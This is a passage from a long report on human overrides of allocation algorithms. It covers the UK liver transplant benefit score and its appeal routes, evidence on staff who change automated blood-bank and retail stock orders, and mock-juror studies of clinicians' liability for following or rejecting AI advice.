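*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a 2023 letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues, raised a different problem. Patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension.

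One possible reason is that someone with a small tumour may have a liver that still works fairly well. If the model predicts that this person will live 1,000 days without a transplant and 1,500 with one, the score is only 500. But while the patient waits with a low ranking, the tumour may grow within months to the point where a transplant can no longer cure them.

NHSBT detected the disadvantage through its monitoring and adjusted the calculation. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change had worked. They also wanted independent experts to review the calculation and NHSBT to explain it publicly. The number of inputs is also unclear, since the Lancet letter lists 21 for the recipient and seven for the donor, while the current policy lists 16 and six.

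### Deaths on the waiting list

The transplant service's main published defence of the scheme is an evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. It reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplantation did not worsen. It also reports that the service investigates signs that some patients may be disadvantaged.

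Later figures are less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the elective list (everyone except emergencies) died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it. NHSBT reports 6 to 12 per cent for the yearly groups since, so at least one group did slightly worse than patients had before. The pandemic closed several centres for a time, and the supply of livers varies from year to year, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score, whether the figures are good or bad. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

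### The human routes that remain

Several routes still allow people to make decisions that the score does not determine:

| Route | Who decides | Time allowed or taken |
|---|---|---|
| Super-urgent list | The patient's centre, under national criteria and peer review | 45 minutes to answer each offer |
| Declining a named offer | The named patient's centre | 45 minutes |
| Liver from a donor whose heart has stopped | The centre in the donor's zone, then its linked centre | 45 minutes for each offer |
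| Fast-track offer | Each interested centre, for its own patients | 45 minutes, all centres at once |
| Appeal to join the waiting list | A panel of the other centres | Five working days, or 12 hours if super-urgent |
| Changing the score | NHSBT and its Liver Advisory Group | From months to more than five years |

The super-urgent list is for people who will probably die within days, for example because a healthy liver has suddenly failed. They are offered livers before everyone else, and among those with a compatible blood group, the first to register receives the first offer. From March 2017 to September 2025 they made up 11 per cent of registrations.

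A patient may join the super-urgent list after another centre has accepted a liver for somebody less ill. Until surgeons implant the liver, the new patient's centre can ask the other centre to give it up. If the first patient already knows about the offer, it stands unless both surgeons agree to withdraw it. Surgeons can also change the order within the super-urgent list if they consult the centres ranked above them and tell NHSBT the result. The policy explicitly gives them this authority, but NHSBT does not monitor whether one centre later returns the favour to another.

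The power to decline a named offer is much more limited. A centre that refuses a liver for the named patient cannot redirect it to someone lower on the match run. If a patient is fortieth, their surgeon has no say over the first 39 offers, except those for other patients at the same centre. Refusals are common enough that a high score does not guarantee a transplant. In seven and a half years, 69 patients received 11 or more offers, and one received 34.

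Fast-track offering restores the surgeon's choice of patient. It begins when seven named patients' centres have refused a liver because of its condition or the donor's, or when no centre has a use for the liver once surgeons have clamped the donor's blood supply. NHSBT then offers the liver to every centre at the same time. If several accept, an emergency patient comes first, and otherwise the liver goes to the centre highest in the offering sequence. A centre's place normally depends on its highest-scoring patient, but the centre may give the liver to any compatible patient on its list. A patient like B can therefore benefit from the high score of another patient at the same hospital.

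This is a pre-authorised override of the kind that the American network was still drafting for kidneys. Its weakness is the time it may take to begin. Seven consecutive refusals at 45 minutes each would take 5 hours and 15 minutes, though many centres must answer sooner. NHSBT (2020) listed an earlier set of triggers, including refusal by three centres or the passing of five hours. Of 2,006 livers that reached the fast track, 777 led to a transplant. Some of the other 1,229 were probably unsafe for anyone, so not all were avoidable losses.

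### Appeals that do not change the ranking

A doctor whose patient does not meet the criteria for the waiting list can appeal to the National Appeals Panel, created in 2011. Each of the seven centres except the one appealing has a vote, and an appeal needs four votes to succeed. The panel approved 128 of the 149 appeals it received up to the end of 2020.

But it decides only whether a patient may join a list. An approved elective patient is then ranked by the same score as everyone else, and that score may be low for the same reason the case was unusual. Of 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 23 did not get a transplant, and ten of those came off the list because their condition had worsened. B already meets the criteria and so has nothing to appeal against.

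NHSBT changes the order by hand for some groups. NHSBT's *Registration process for non-standard liver indication requests* (2026) covers children whose priority the service has formally agreed and adults with acute-on-chronic liver failure, a sudden collapse in someone with long-standing liver disease. These patients share a high-priority tier with hepatoblastoma (a childhood liver cancer) patients, and NHSBT adds points to put them in the agreed order. This pre-authorised override helps only patients in a recognised group.

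A doctor can also make sure the score uses current information. NHSBT's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that centres must send regular updates so the software can rank patients on their latest results. If B's kidneys failed last week and the record is a month old, a prompt update could raise B's score before the next liver arrives. An update will not help if the record is correct and the formula is the problem.

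### How long it takes to revise the score

NHSBT has statutory responsibility for allocation policy, and changes to the liver score normally go through the Liver Advisory Group. In 2021 statisticians updating the weights got unexpected results. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), they examined the effect of the registration year used as the model's baseline. That spring the group agreed to change the baseline from the earliest year in the data to the most recent period, 2013 to 2016. Such a technical choice can affect the predictions for every patient on the list. The updated weights took effect on 4 October 2022, about a year and a half after the group's decision.

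The updated model found that being in hospital was a significant predictor for patients without cancer. NHSBT overrode this finding on 23 May 2023 by setting the factor to zero, after the scheme's monitoring committee and a core group of the Liver Advisory Group discussed it. Hospital status remains on the policy's list of inputs.

*Automating Organ Allocation at NHSBT*, from Learning Library, reproduces a talk given before the liver scheme began, in which a speaker from the service said that a new allocation scheme used to take about two years to introduce. Offering an organ involved at least 96 steps, and staff kept the names of urgent patients on a whiteboard. For hearts, new software with rules that staff could edit had automated about 40 of the steps and cut the time to introduce a scheme to roughly six months.

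Experience with livers has been less encouraging. In September 2019 an untested change went into the liver software alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes, and for eight days it altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. The larger problem has been the failure to make agreed changes. According to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response of 29 September 2025 to NHSBT's draft review of the scheme, NHSBT acknowledged in the draft that some agreed adjustments had gone unimplemented for more than five years. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in early adulthood.

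The draft accepted much of the criticism. It recommended a score based on need that would include more than the risk of death, possibly with a measure of quality of life. It also recommended that age no longer count as an unadjusted factor. Patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard exception points, and everyone concerned could use a tool to calculate a patient's priority. Patients would also gain a way to appeal against their priority, which the existing panel does not offer.

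The review was complete by December 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead its implementation but gave no starting date. Rowe, who co-wrote both papers criticising the score, now shares responsibility for replacing it. The procedure that took effect in March 2026 still relied on the hepatoblastoma tier and added points, so the old structure remained in use at least three months after the review was complete.

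### Helping one patient or changing the rule

Patient B can expect to live about 900 days without a transplant, which is long enough to wait for a revision on the timetable of 2021 and 2022 but not for one that took five years. A patient whose tumour is growing may not be able to wait for either. Until the rule changes, both patients depend mainly on livers that are not allocated by the score.

According to the allocation policy, those livers, from donors whose hearts have stopped, are roughly twice as likely to fail as others. A surgeon may reasonably accept that risk for B, because waiting is dangerous too. But the young patient, who needs the liver to last longest, receives a riskier organ because the formula gave the safer ones to others. Patients at a centre with few such donors nearby may not be offered one of these livers at all.

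An appeal over priority could be much faster. If a panel decided within five working days, as the present one does for elective patients, B would lose very little time. The panel could not decide during a 45-minute offer, so B's doctors would have to apply before a suitable liver appeared. They would also need to know B's score and what had produced it. PSC Support considers a visible score essential for any appeal to work.

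The panel would face a harder question than the present panel does, because moving B up the list would push other patients down. Its members would see B's file, but not necessarily those of the patients B would overtake. If the other centres kept their votes, they would also be judging a request that could deprive their own patients of a liver. A few successful appeals could correct rare mistakes. But if hundreds of young patients could make the same case as B, deciding each appeal separately would favour those whose doctors were most willing to appeal, and the committee should change the formula instead.

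PSC Support therefore wants transplant centres to keep choosing which of their patients receive livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, until a new scheme has proved fair. It calls this local choice a lifeline for some of its patients. Ranking patients nationally for these livers could make access more equal between centres. But if NHSBT did this before correcting the score or opening an appeal route, B's surgeon would lose the main remaining way to help B.

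## Studies of staff who change automated stock orders

A laboratory manager's change to an automated blood order is an improvement only if the software's original quantity would have led to a worse result. Researchers have hardly tested whether such changes improve results in blood banks, and the studies of skipped organ candidates could not determine whether overrides improve results in transplants. Most of the evidence comes from shops and warehouses.

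### Red cell orders in Nova Scotia

On 1 June 2015, the health authority for central Nova Scotia began using an ordering algorithm that Calvino Cheng and his colleagues designed. Canadian Blood Services' *A novel red cell inventory ordering algorithm* describes how it works. The software uses a fixed calculation rather than machine learning. Twice a day, it compares a rolling average of demand with current stock and reports to technologists how many red cell units to order. It also scans patients' blood counts and blood groups to estimate who may soon need a transfusion, a measure the designers call an "anemia index".

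Hospitals often set their stock thresholds by hand, and the thresholds can depend partly on how much stock staff feel comfortable with. Many technologists remember a "bad bleeder", a patient who bled heavily, and Canadian Blood Services notes that such memories can affect how much blood they keep. One vivid case is evidence of a real risk but a poor guide to how often it will happen again.

Acting on the memory can waste more blood when the hospital rarely uses the blood group. If a technologist keeps ten extra units of a group that the hospital uses at 12 units a day, staff could use all ten within a day. But if the hospital uses only one unit of group AB a week, at least four of ten extra AB units will expire, because red cells last six weeks at most.

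| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Red cell units transfused | 14,238 | 14,904 |
| Units expired | 228 | 98 |
| Expired units of groups O and A | 63 | 8 |
| Expired units of groups B and AB | 165 | 90 |
| Expiry rate | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Average stock also fell by about 20 per cent, and staff saved at least half an hour each working day. This is a before-and-after comparison at one health authority, so other changes may have contributed. The published results do not include how many orders technologists changed, or how often the hospitals had shortages or urgent deliveries, which might become more common with less stock. The algorithm probably reduced waste, but nobody can tell from these figures whether the changes technologists still made to its orders helped.

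### Platelets that come back unused

A hospital also has to decide which unit to issue when a ward requests platelets. Laboratories normally issue the oldest first, but an old unit that comes back unused may expire before another patient needs it. At University College London Hospitals, 8 per cent of the platelet units issued in 2015 and 2016 were never transfused.

Farrington, Alimam and colleagues (2024), in *Many happy returns*, used machine learning to predict which requests would leave a unit unused. Under their proposed policy, the laboratory would issue its youngest unit for those requests and its oldest for the rest. They trained the model on 17,297 requests and tested it on another 9,353. Given one request that left a unit unused and one that did not, the model ranked them correctly 74 per cent of the time. In a simulation of the hospital, the policy cut waste by 14 per cent, from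 about 91 to 78 units in every 10,000, without causing more shortages.

In the simulation, staff always followed the policy, but Farrington and colleagues acknowledge that real staff may not act on predictions. If staff ignored half the policy's recommendations at random, the saving would probably fall by about half. They could also do better than the model, for instance if a ward had just phoned to say an operation might not go ahead. The hospital was considering applying the new policy through simple rules based on the model and expert knowledge, which would avoid the cost of connecting its software systems.

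In *Heuristic platelet issuing policies for an integrated ABO blood bank system*, Chithraponnu and Umamaheswari (2026) observed that stock models still often overlook human factors. Their own policy for issuing platelets has also been tested only in simulation.

### Evidence from shops and warehouses

One of the more favourable results comes from a study of supermarket managers. In *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2007) examined 19,417 item-store combinations at five stores of one chain. Managers consistently moved automated orders from busy days to quieter ones. They appeared to allow for the work of handling goods in the store and the sales that better availability could bring, both of which the software ignored. The researchers then wrote a procedure that imitated these changes, and it spread the work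 more evenly than the managers had, with similar average stock. Much of what the managers knew was therefore regular enough to include in the ordering rule.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants' overrides at a car parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. Past sales are a poor guide to demand for a new product, so a merchant who knows the market has more to add. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) recommends that firms feed such knowledge into the algorithm. For example, buyers might choose which products to stock and let the algorithm divide the stock among stores.

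Warehouse workers may depart from an instruction because it is awkward to carry out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. The packers changed the software's packing instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some had found a better solution, while others could not or would not follow the instruction exactly. About three quarters of the changes in box size were to a larger box, and packing then took about 50 per cent longer, according to slides from Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute.

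The researchers used machine learning to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and changed the instruction in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new software. Among the targeted packages, the switching rate fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. The trial tested better instructions, so it did not measure how good the packers' own choices were.

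More recent studies describe human changes fairly positively. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, introduced a basic moving-average system in some stores of a Chinese chain and left others unchanged. Service levels improved by 2.9 per cent without extra stock, and managers spent 36.5 per cent less time on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items early or in larger amounts because they expected a rise in demand that the system had not detected. Chong, in *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, gives the example of ordering more drinks for a heatwave. But Li, Wang and Xu compared stores with and without the system, so their results cannot separate the benefit of the recommendations from that of the managers' changes.

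Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, made that separation in a classroom experiment. Sixty-nine participants managed simulated stock using real demand data and were scored on profit. A standard ordering formula scored 0.376 alone and 0.466 when people could change its orders. A large language model (software trained to process text) that could revise the formula's orders scored 0.482 alone and 0.534 when people had the final say. People did especially well when a delivery had gone missing and the model had not detected it. When people could only give the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model's score alone.

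The participants were not professional buyers. The simple formula could not detect a sudden shift in demand, so they had an obvious weakness to correct. They could also see the full demand after running out of stock, which real shops and hospitals often cannot.

### When people are most likely to help

In these studies, people tend to help when they have recent, specific information that the software lacks. Evidence from courts is similar. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of judicial decisions, describes an analysis of extra case information, such as homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation. It reports that adding this information made it easier to predict the decisions of judges who outperformed the algorithm, but harder to predict those of judges who did worse. The better judges had apparently used the extra information.

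The size of a change may also indicate whether it will help. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Fildes and others of demand forecasts at four companies. Small adjustments to the software's forecast tended to make it less accurate, and larger ones tended to improve it. One likely explanation is that people make large changes only when they have a definite reason, while small changes often reflect habit or a reaction to random variation.

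*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk on a field experiment in shops, describes managers who postponed recommended orders, increased order quantities and placed orders the system had not recommended. They departed from the system most when it was accurate and complied more when it was inaccurate, a pattern the abstract calls a "compliance trap". It suggests that managers trust their own judgement when demand is easy to forecast and rely on the system when forecasting is hard, which is also when the system performs worst.

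Algorithm aversion is another possible cause of bad overrides. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) defines it as discounting an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperforms the available person. A technologist who remembers one weekend when the recommended order ran out might add units every weekend afterwards. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, leads people without expertise to give algorithmic advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Both can affect the same workplace, so a high or low override rate does not show whether staff are overriding well.

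Managers at the clothing chain Zara were more likely to override pricing advice when they had too many recommendations to check, according to IESE, a Spanish business school. Clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved led the managers who had overridden the advice most to follow it more often.

### What carries over to blood

The finding that specific information helped in the shops should also apply to hospital laboratories. A laboratory manager may know, for example, that a liver transplant starts tonight or that yesterday's delivery never arrived. Hospitals can also enter some of this information into the system beforehand, as Nova Scotia did with patients' blood counts. Australia's National Blood Authority advises laboratories to ask clinicians for their requirements in advance and to set trigger levels that discourage unnecessary orders.

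The effect sizes do not carry over, because they measure the wrong thing for a hospital. If some of the car parts merchants' lost profit came from holding too much stock, a hospital might accept the same loss to avoid running out during a haemorrhage. Shops also run short of some product almost every day, which gives researchers plenty of cases, while a single hospital may see very few haemorrhages large enough to exhaust its stock. When group A cells run out, staff can give group O, so a shortage of A may show up only as high demand for O.

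Alibaba's experience with large orders is relevant to hospitals because they also draw on a shared supply. Between August 2020 and November 2021, the company let algorithms make ordering decisions that its buyers could not override. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* reports that, during severe disruption, human buyers placed larger orders than the algorithms did, but their products sold out more often. Suppliers took longer to fill large orders when every retailer wanted more, and the algorithms allowed for this. Alibaba's algorithms used machine learning and some of the researchers worked there, so the result may not apply to a blood bank's simple stock target. But NHSBT faced a similar problem when it told hospitals not to build up O D negative stock for a bank holiday.

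### Testing an override rule

An override rule helps only if, among the cases people override, their choices do better than the machine's would have done:

benefit = harm from the machine's orders, had they gone ahead − harm from the orders staff placed instead

A fair comparison of staff and software looks at the orders staff changed and what the software had proposed for those same orders. Suppose software proposes 1,000 orders, of which staff accept 900 and change 100. If 45 of the accepted orders (5 per cent) and 20 of the changed orders (20 per cent) turn out wrong, the fourfold difference doesn't show that staff are more error-prone than the software, because they may have changed the hardest orders.

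The hospital's records show 65 errors whether the overrides prevented errors or added them. If the software would have been wrong in 30 of the overridden orders, the overrides prevented 10 errors, and there would have been 75 without them. If it would have been wrong in only 10, the overrides added 10 errors, and there would have been 55 without them.

Errors also differ in the harm they do. Take the second case, in which staff made twice as many errors as the software would have made. Suppose that most of the staff's errors left surplus blood, while several of the software's would have left the hospital short. Count each surplus as 1 unit of harm and each shortage as 20:

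| | Shortages | Surpluses | Total errors | Harm in normal times | Harm in a national shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders staff placed | 1 | 19 | 20 | 39 | 115 |
| Software's original orders | 4 | 6 | 10 | 86 | 110 |

In normal times, the overrides prevent three shortages but cause 13 more surpluses, so they help if a shortage is more than 13/3, or about 4.3, times as harmful as a surplus.

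The last column shows the result if, in a national shortage, each surplus has a one in five chance of leaving another hospital short. That adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the harm of every surplus, raising it from 1 to 5. The same overrides then do slightly more harm than the software's orders, although the hospital that made them still sees only the shortages it avoided. During an amber alert, a blood service may therefore have good reason to restrict overrides that it would otherwise encourage.

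The danger of a shortage does not by itself justify adding units to an order, because the stock target may already allow for it. In the standard formula that Baek and colleagues use, the target depends on this ratio:

target chance of meeting demand = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)

If a missing unit is 20 times as bad as a surplus one, the target probability of meeting demand is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A hospital that aims for 99 per cent is treating a missing unit as about 99 times as bad. Because the target already accounts for the danger of a shortage, a manager who adds ten units only because shortages can kill counts that danger twice. The extra units are justified if the manager expects more demand than the software does or thinks the hospital has set the target too low, though in the second case it would be better to change the target.

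The test also leaves out the 45 wrong orders that staff accepted, so a hospital would pass if its staff made a few excellent changes but missed many wrong orders.

### The unseen alternative

Testing whether a change to an automated order helped requires knowing what the original order would have done, which nobody sees once staff change it. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) built a mathematical model of how this missing information affects a person who supervises a machine. In their example, a machine advises a doctor on whether to perform a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. Without one, the doctor's opinion of the machine stays the same.

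Because the doctor learns only from cases that end in action, more experience does not always correct a mistaken opinion. Under some conditions, the doctor never works out whether the machine is better and keeps overruling it occasionally. Under others, the doctor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) explains that frequent overriding therefore need not be a sign of aversion to algorithms. The model shows that this can happen to a careful supervisor, but not how often it does.

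Stock orders are easier to check than biopsies because a reviewer can often work out what would have happened if staff had not changed the order. Suppose the software proposed 11 units, the manager ordered 21, and stock never fell below 14 before the next delivery. The software's order would have left at least 4 units in stock, so the extra 10 were unnecessary. If stock had fallen to 6, the software's order would have left the hospital 4 units short. The reviewer can calculate this only if someone kept a record of the software's figure.

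It also assumes that staff would have used the same amount of blood either way. With less in the refrigerator, they might have postponed an operation or transfused more sparingly, as hospitals did during the OneBlood attack. A manager's decision to cut an order is harder to check, because if the hospital runs out, its records will include how much blood patients received but may not include how much they needed.

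Two Chinese retailers that tested ordering software based on machine learning dealt differently with the problem of not knowing what would have happened without it. *DeepStock* (2026) describes how Alibaba calculated what its old algorithm would have done in April 2025 and compared that with the new one's actual results. With the new algorithm, goods spent one or two days less in stock, with no distinguishable difference in how often products ran out. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day experiment at JD.com in September 2025. The researchers left stockouts, which would be the most important result for a blood bank, out of the evaluation because they could not infer what would otherwise have happened.

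### Logs, audits and trials

The cheapest remedy is to log every override, recording the software's proposed order, the order staff placed, the reason for the change, and the lowest stock level before the next delivery. *Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* describes a similar log for transfusions. From November 2016, the hospital's software showed an alert when a clinician ordered red cells for a patient whose haemoglobin was above 70 grams per litre. The clinician could cancel the order or choose a reason for continuing.

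*Improving Blood Transfusion Practices in a Community Hospital Setting* reports that 178 orders set off the alert in three months. After duplicates were removed, four doctors in training, supervised by a senior colleague, reviewed the records of 144 orders against national guidelines. Such a review can establish whether a decision was reasonable on the information available, but not how the patient would have fared without the transfusion. It also depends on staff giving honest reasons, and those in a hurry may pick the first one on the list.

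A hospital should review a random sample of orders, including some that staff accepted. If it reviews only orders that led to an incident, it will mostly see failures, which is also a problem with reports of ignored laboratory warnings. NHS Blood and Transplant guidance already makes the transfusion lead or a designated inventory manager responsible for spotting overstocking and rising waste, and that person could run the review.

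One hospital may need a long time to tell whether its staff or the software makes better decisions. In the more favourable version of the worked example, staff might have corrected 18 of the software's errors and introduced 8 of their own. Even if staff and software were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8 times in 100. Hospitals would learn faster by pooling their logs, particularly about rare shortages.

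Randomised trials test overrides most directly, because they let some of the machine's decisions stand when people want to change them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two such trials at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where managers can override the software's discounts. The first covered 32,000 products for which a company measure predicted that the manager's price would do relatively badly. Blocking those prices raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products across the whole range. Blocking every human price reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit, but the overrides that the measure rated highly increased profit. The company could therefore keep the promising overrides and question the others before they took effect.

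A hospital could first test randomly blocking staff overrides on platelet issuing, where the choice is often between an older and a younger unit that would both suit the patient. No hospital should do this with emergency blood. When a scientist wanted to issue a platelet unit other than the one recommended, the computer would randomly allow the change half the time, and the hospital would compare how many units expired in each group. The trial would have to exclude patients who need fresher platelets, but specialists disagree about who they are. Farrington and colleagues cite a review that found no link between storage time and outcomes in critically ill or haematology patients, while Chithraponnu and Umamaheswari give fresh units priority for some patients, including those with cancer.

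## Who is blamed when a recommendation is followed or ignored

A hospital can use a log of the software's recommendations to learn which overrides work. If a patient is harmed, a lawyer can use the same log to show that a clinician rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. Fear of blame can therefore change what staff do and what they record.

Most research on this subject concerns software, often using machine learning, that advises a doctor about one patient's diagnosis or treatment. The findings only partly apply to blood and organ allocation, because allocation systems mostly apply fixed rules and overriding them can harm a patient the clinician never meets.

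### Four outcomes in negligence law

A patient who sues for negligence must generally prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused harm by doing so. Only two of the four possible outcomes are therefore likely to lead to a claim:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Usually no avoidable harm | Possible harm, and a claim that the clinician should have questioned the advice |
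| Clinician rejected it | Possible harm, and a claim that the clinician should have listened | Usually no avoidable harm |

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) gave an influential early account of how American law would treat these cases. Courts have traditionally compared a doctor's treatment with standard care, meaning what competent doctors normally do. A doctor who gives the standard dose of a drug is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if the software advised against it, while one who harms a patient with an unusual dose risks liability even if the software recommended it.

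The safest use of medical AI under this test is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, according to a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. But software that only confirms standard care adds little. HealthExec reported that Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

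The law is still unsettled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, concludes that using medical AI is not yet customary and that failing to use it is not yet negligent. A clinician could be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* adds that once guidelines include a validated tool, unreasonably failing to use it could count against a clinician.

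*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors in the United Kingdom would not automatically be negligent for overruling a machine that outperforms the average doctor. The legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. A machine's average accuracy does not settle this, particularly if the doctor cannot see how it reached its result.

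Courts have had few chances to test these arguments. Mello and Guha, in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, found only 51 American cases in which AI or other software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury. One group of these cases, the closest to allocation systems, concerned defects in software that manages care or resources. An opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

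Negligence law also protects some patients affected by an allocation better than others. A bleeding patient's family knows whom to sue if the doctor fails to get blood, but if the doctor takes more than the patient needs and another hospital runs short, patients there will probably never learn why. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages clinicians to favour the patient in front of them.

### How mock jurors judge the doctor

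American juries often decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so several research groups have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the prediction that jurors would punish departures from standard care. In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of 1,356; most of the others had failed comprehension checks.

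Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. A system called Oncology-AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 milligrams every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500. The doctor either followed the advice or chose the other dose, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

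Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so the physicians stood in for those experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

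| Advice and decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, but its other figures imply about 6.07.)

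In 2020, American participants rated a doctor 1.22 points lower for rejecting the machine's advice, whichever dose the patient received, and 0.68 points lower for giving the nonstandard dose, whether or not the machine had recommended it. A doctor who rejected standard advice incurred both penalties. A doctor who rejected nonstandard advice gave the standard dose but still scored slightly lower than one who accepted it, the opposite of what a test based only on standard care would predict.

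Tacconelli and colleagues found the same pattern among American adults, but the penalties had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points. People may have become less impressed by medical AI, though differences in recruitment could also explain the change. German adults gave somewhat more weight to standard care. German physicians were more lenient overall and found it equally reasonable to accept either kind of advice.

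### When the machine saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked a question closer to a verdict: whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. In one invented case the radiologist missed a brain bleed, and in the other a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged one case and 682 the other. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table shows the percentage who sided with the patient:

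| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0 | 56.4 |
| The AI found it | 72.9 | 78.7 |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8 | 73.1 |

When a radiologist missed a bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher if an AI had found the bleed than if there was no AI. If the AI had missed it too, participants were not clearly more lenient toward the radiologist unless they also heard how rarely the AI missed anything.

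Telling participants that half the AI's positive results were false removed the penalty in the brain bleed case but had much less effect in the cancer case. Bernstein suggested in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that many people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. A hospital that knows its software's error rate can correct that impression in court. The equivalent figure for an allocation system would be how often its recommendations proved wrong when staff followed them.

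How a clinician uses the AI can also affect the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* presented 282 people with another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for an independent judgement.

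A laboratory manager could write down a stock order before looking at the software's figure. This would take a minute or two each morning, but it would be a poor rule for emergency blood.

### What the experiments can predict

These results are better evidence of what influences jurors than of how often doctors will lose, because real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and most malpractice claims settle before trial. Even so, Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study of repeated readings, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals could use such findings when deciding whether to settle a case or buy an AI product.

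Participants also gave ratings on a seven-point scale, not verdicts. Only one of the sixteen averages in the two dosage experiments fell below the midpoint of 4, so participants generally found even the less popular decisions fairly reasonable. All of them judged the same cancer case, and Tacconelli and colleagues caution that opinions may change with the stakes or time pressure.

Every invented case also begins after the harm has happened. A doctor deciding what to do has to consider how likely harm is in the first place:

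risk of being held liable = chance of harm × chance of liability if harm occurs

Suppose a doctor is fairly sure that the software is wrong. Following its advice carries a 20 per cent chance of harm and, if harm occurs, a 30 per cent chance of liability, for an overall liability risk of 6 per cent. Rejecting it carries a 5 per cent chance of harm and, if harm occurs, a 60 per cent chance of liability, for an overall risk of 3 per cent. Although jurors would be twice as likely to find the doctor liable for harm after rejecting the advice, rejecting it would still be safer for both doctor and patient. Tobia and colleagues likewise say that a high enough chance of harm should outweigh the legal incentive to follow the machine.

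### Automation bias

Even clinicians who do not fear a lawsuit may follow a machine too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted a check.

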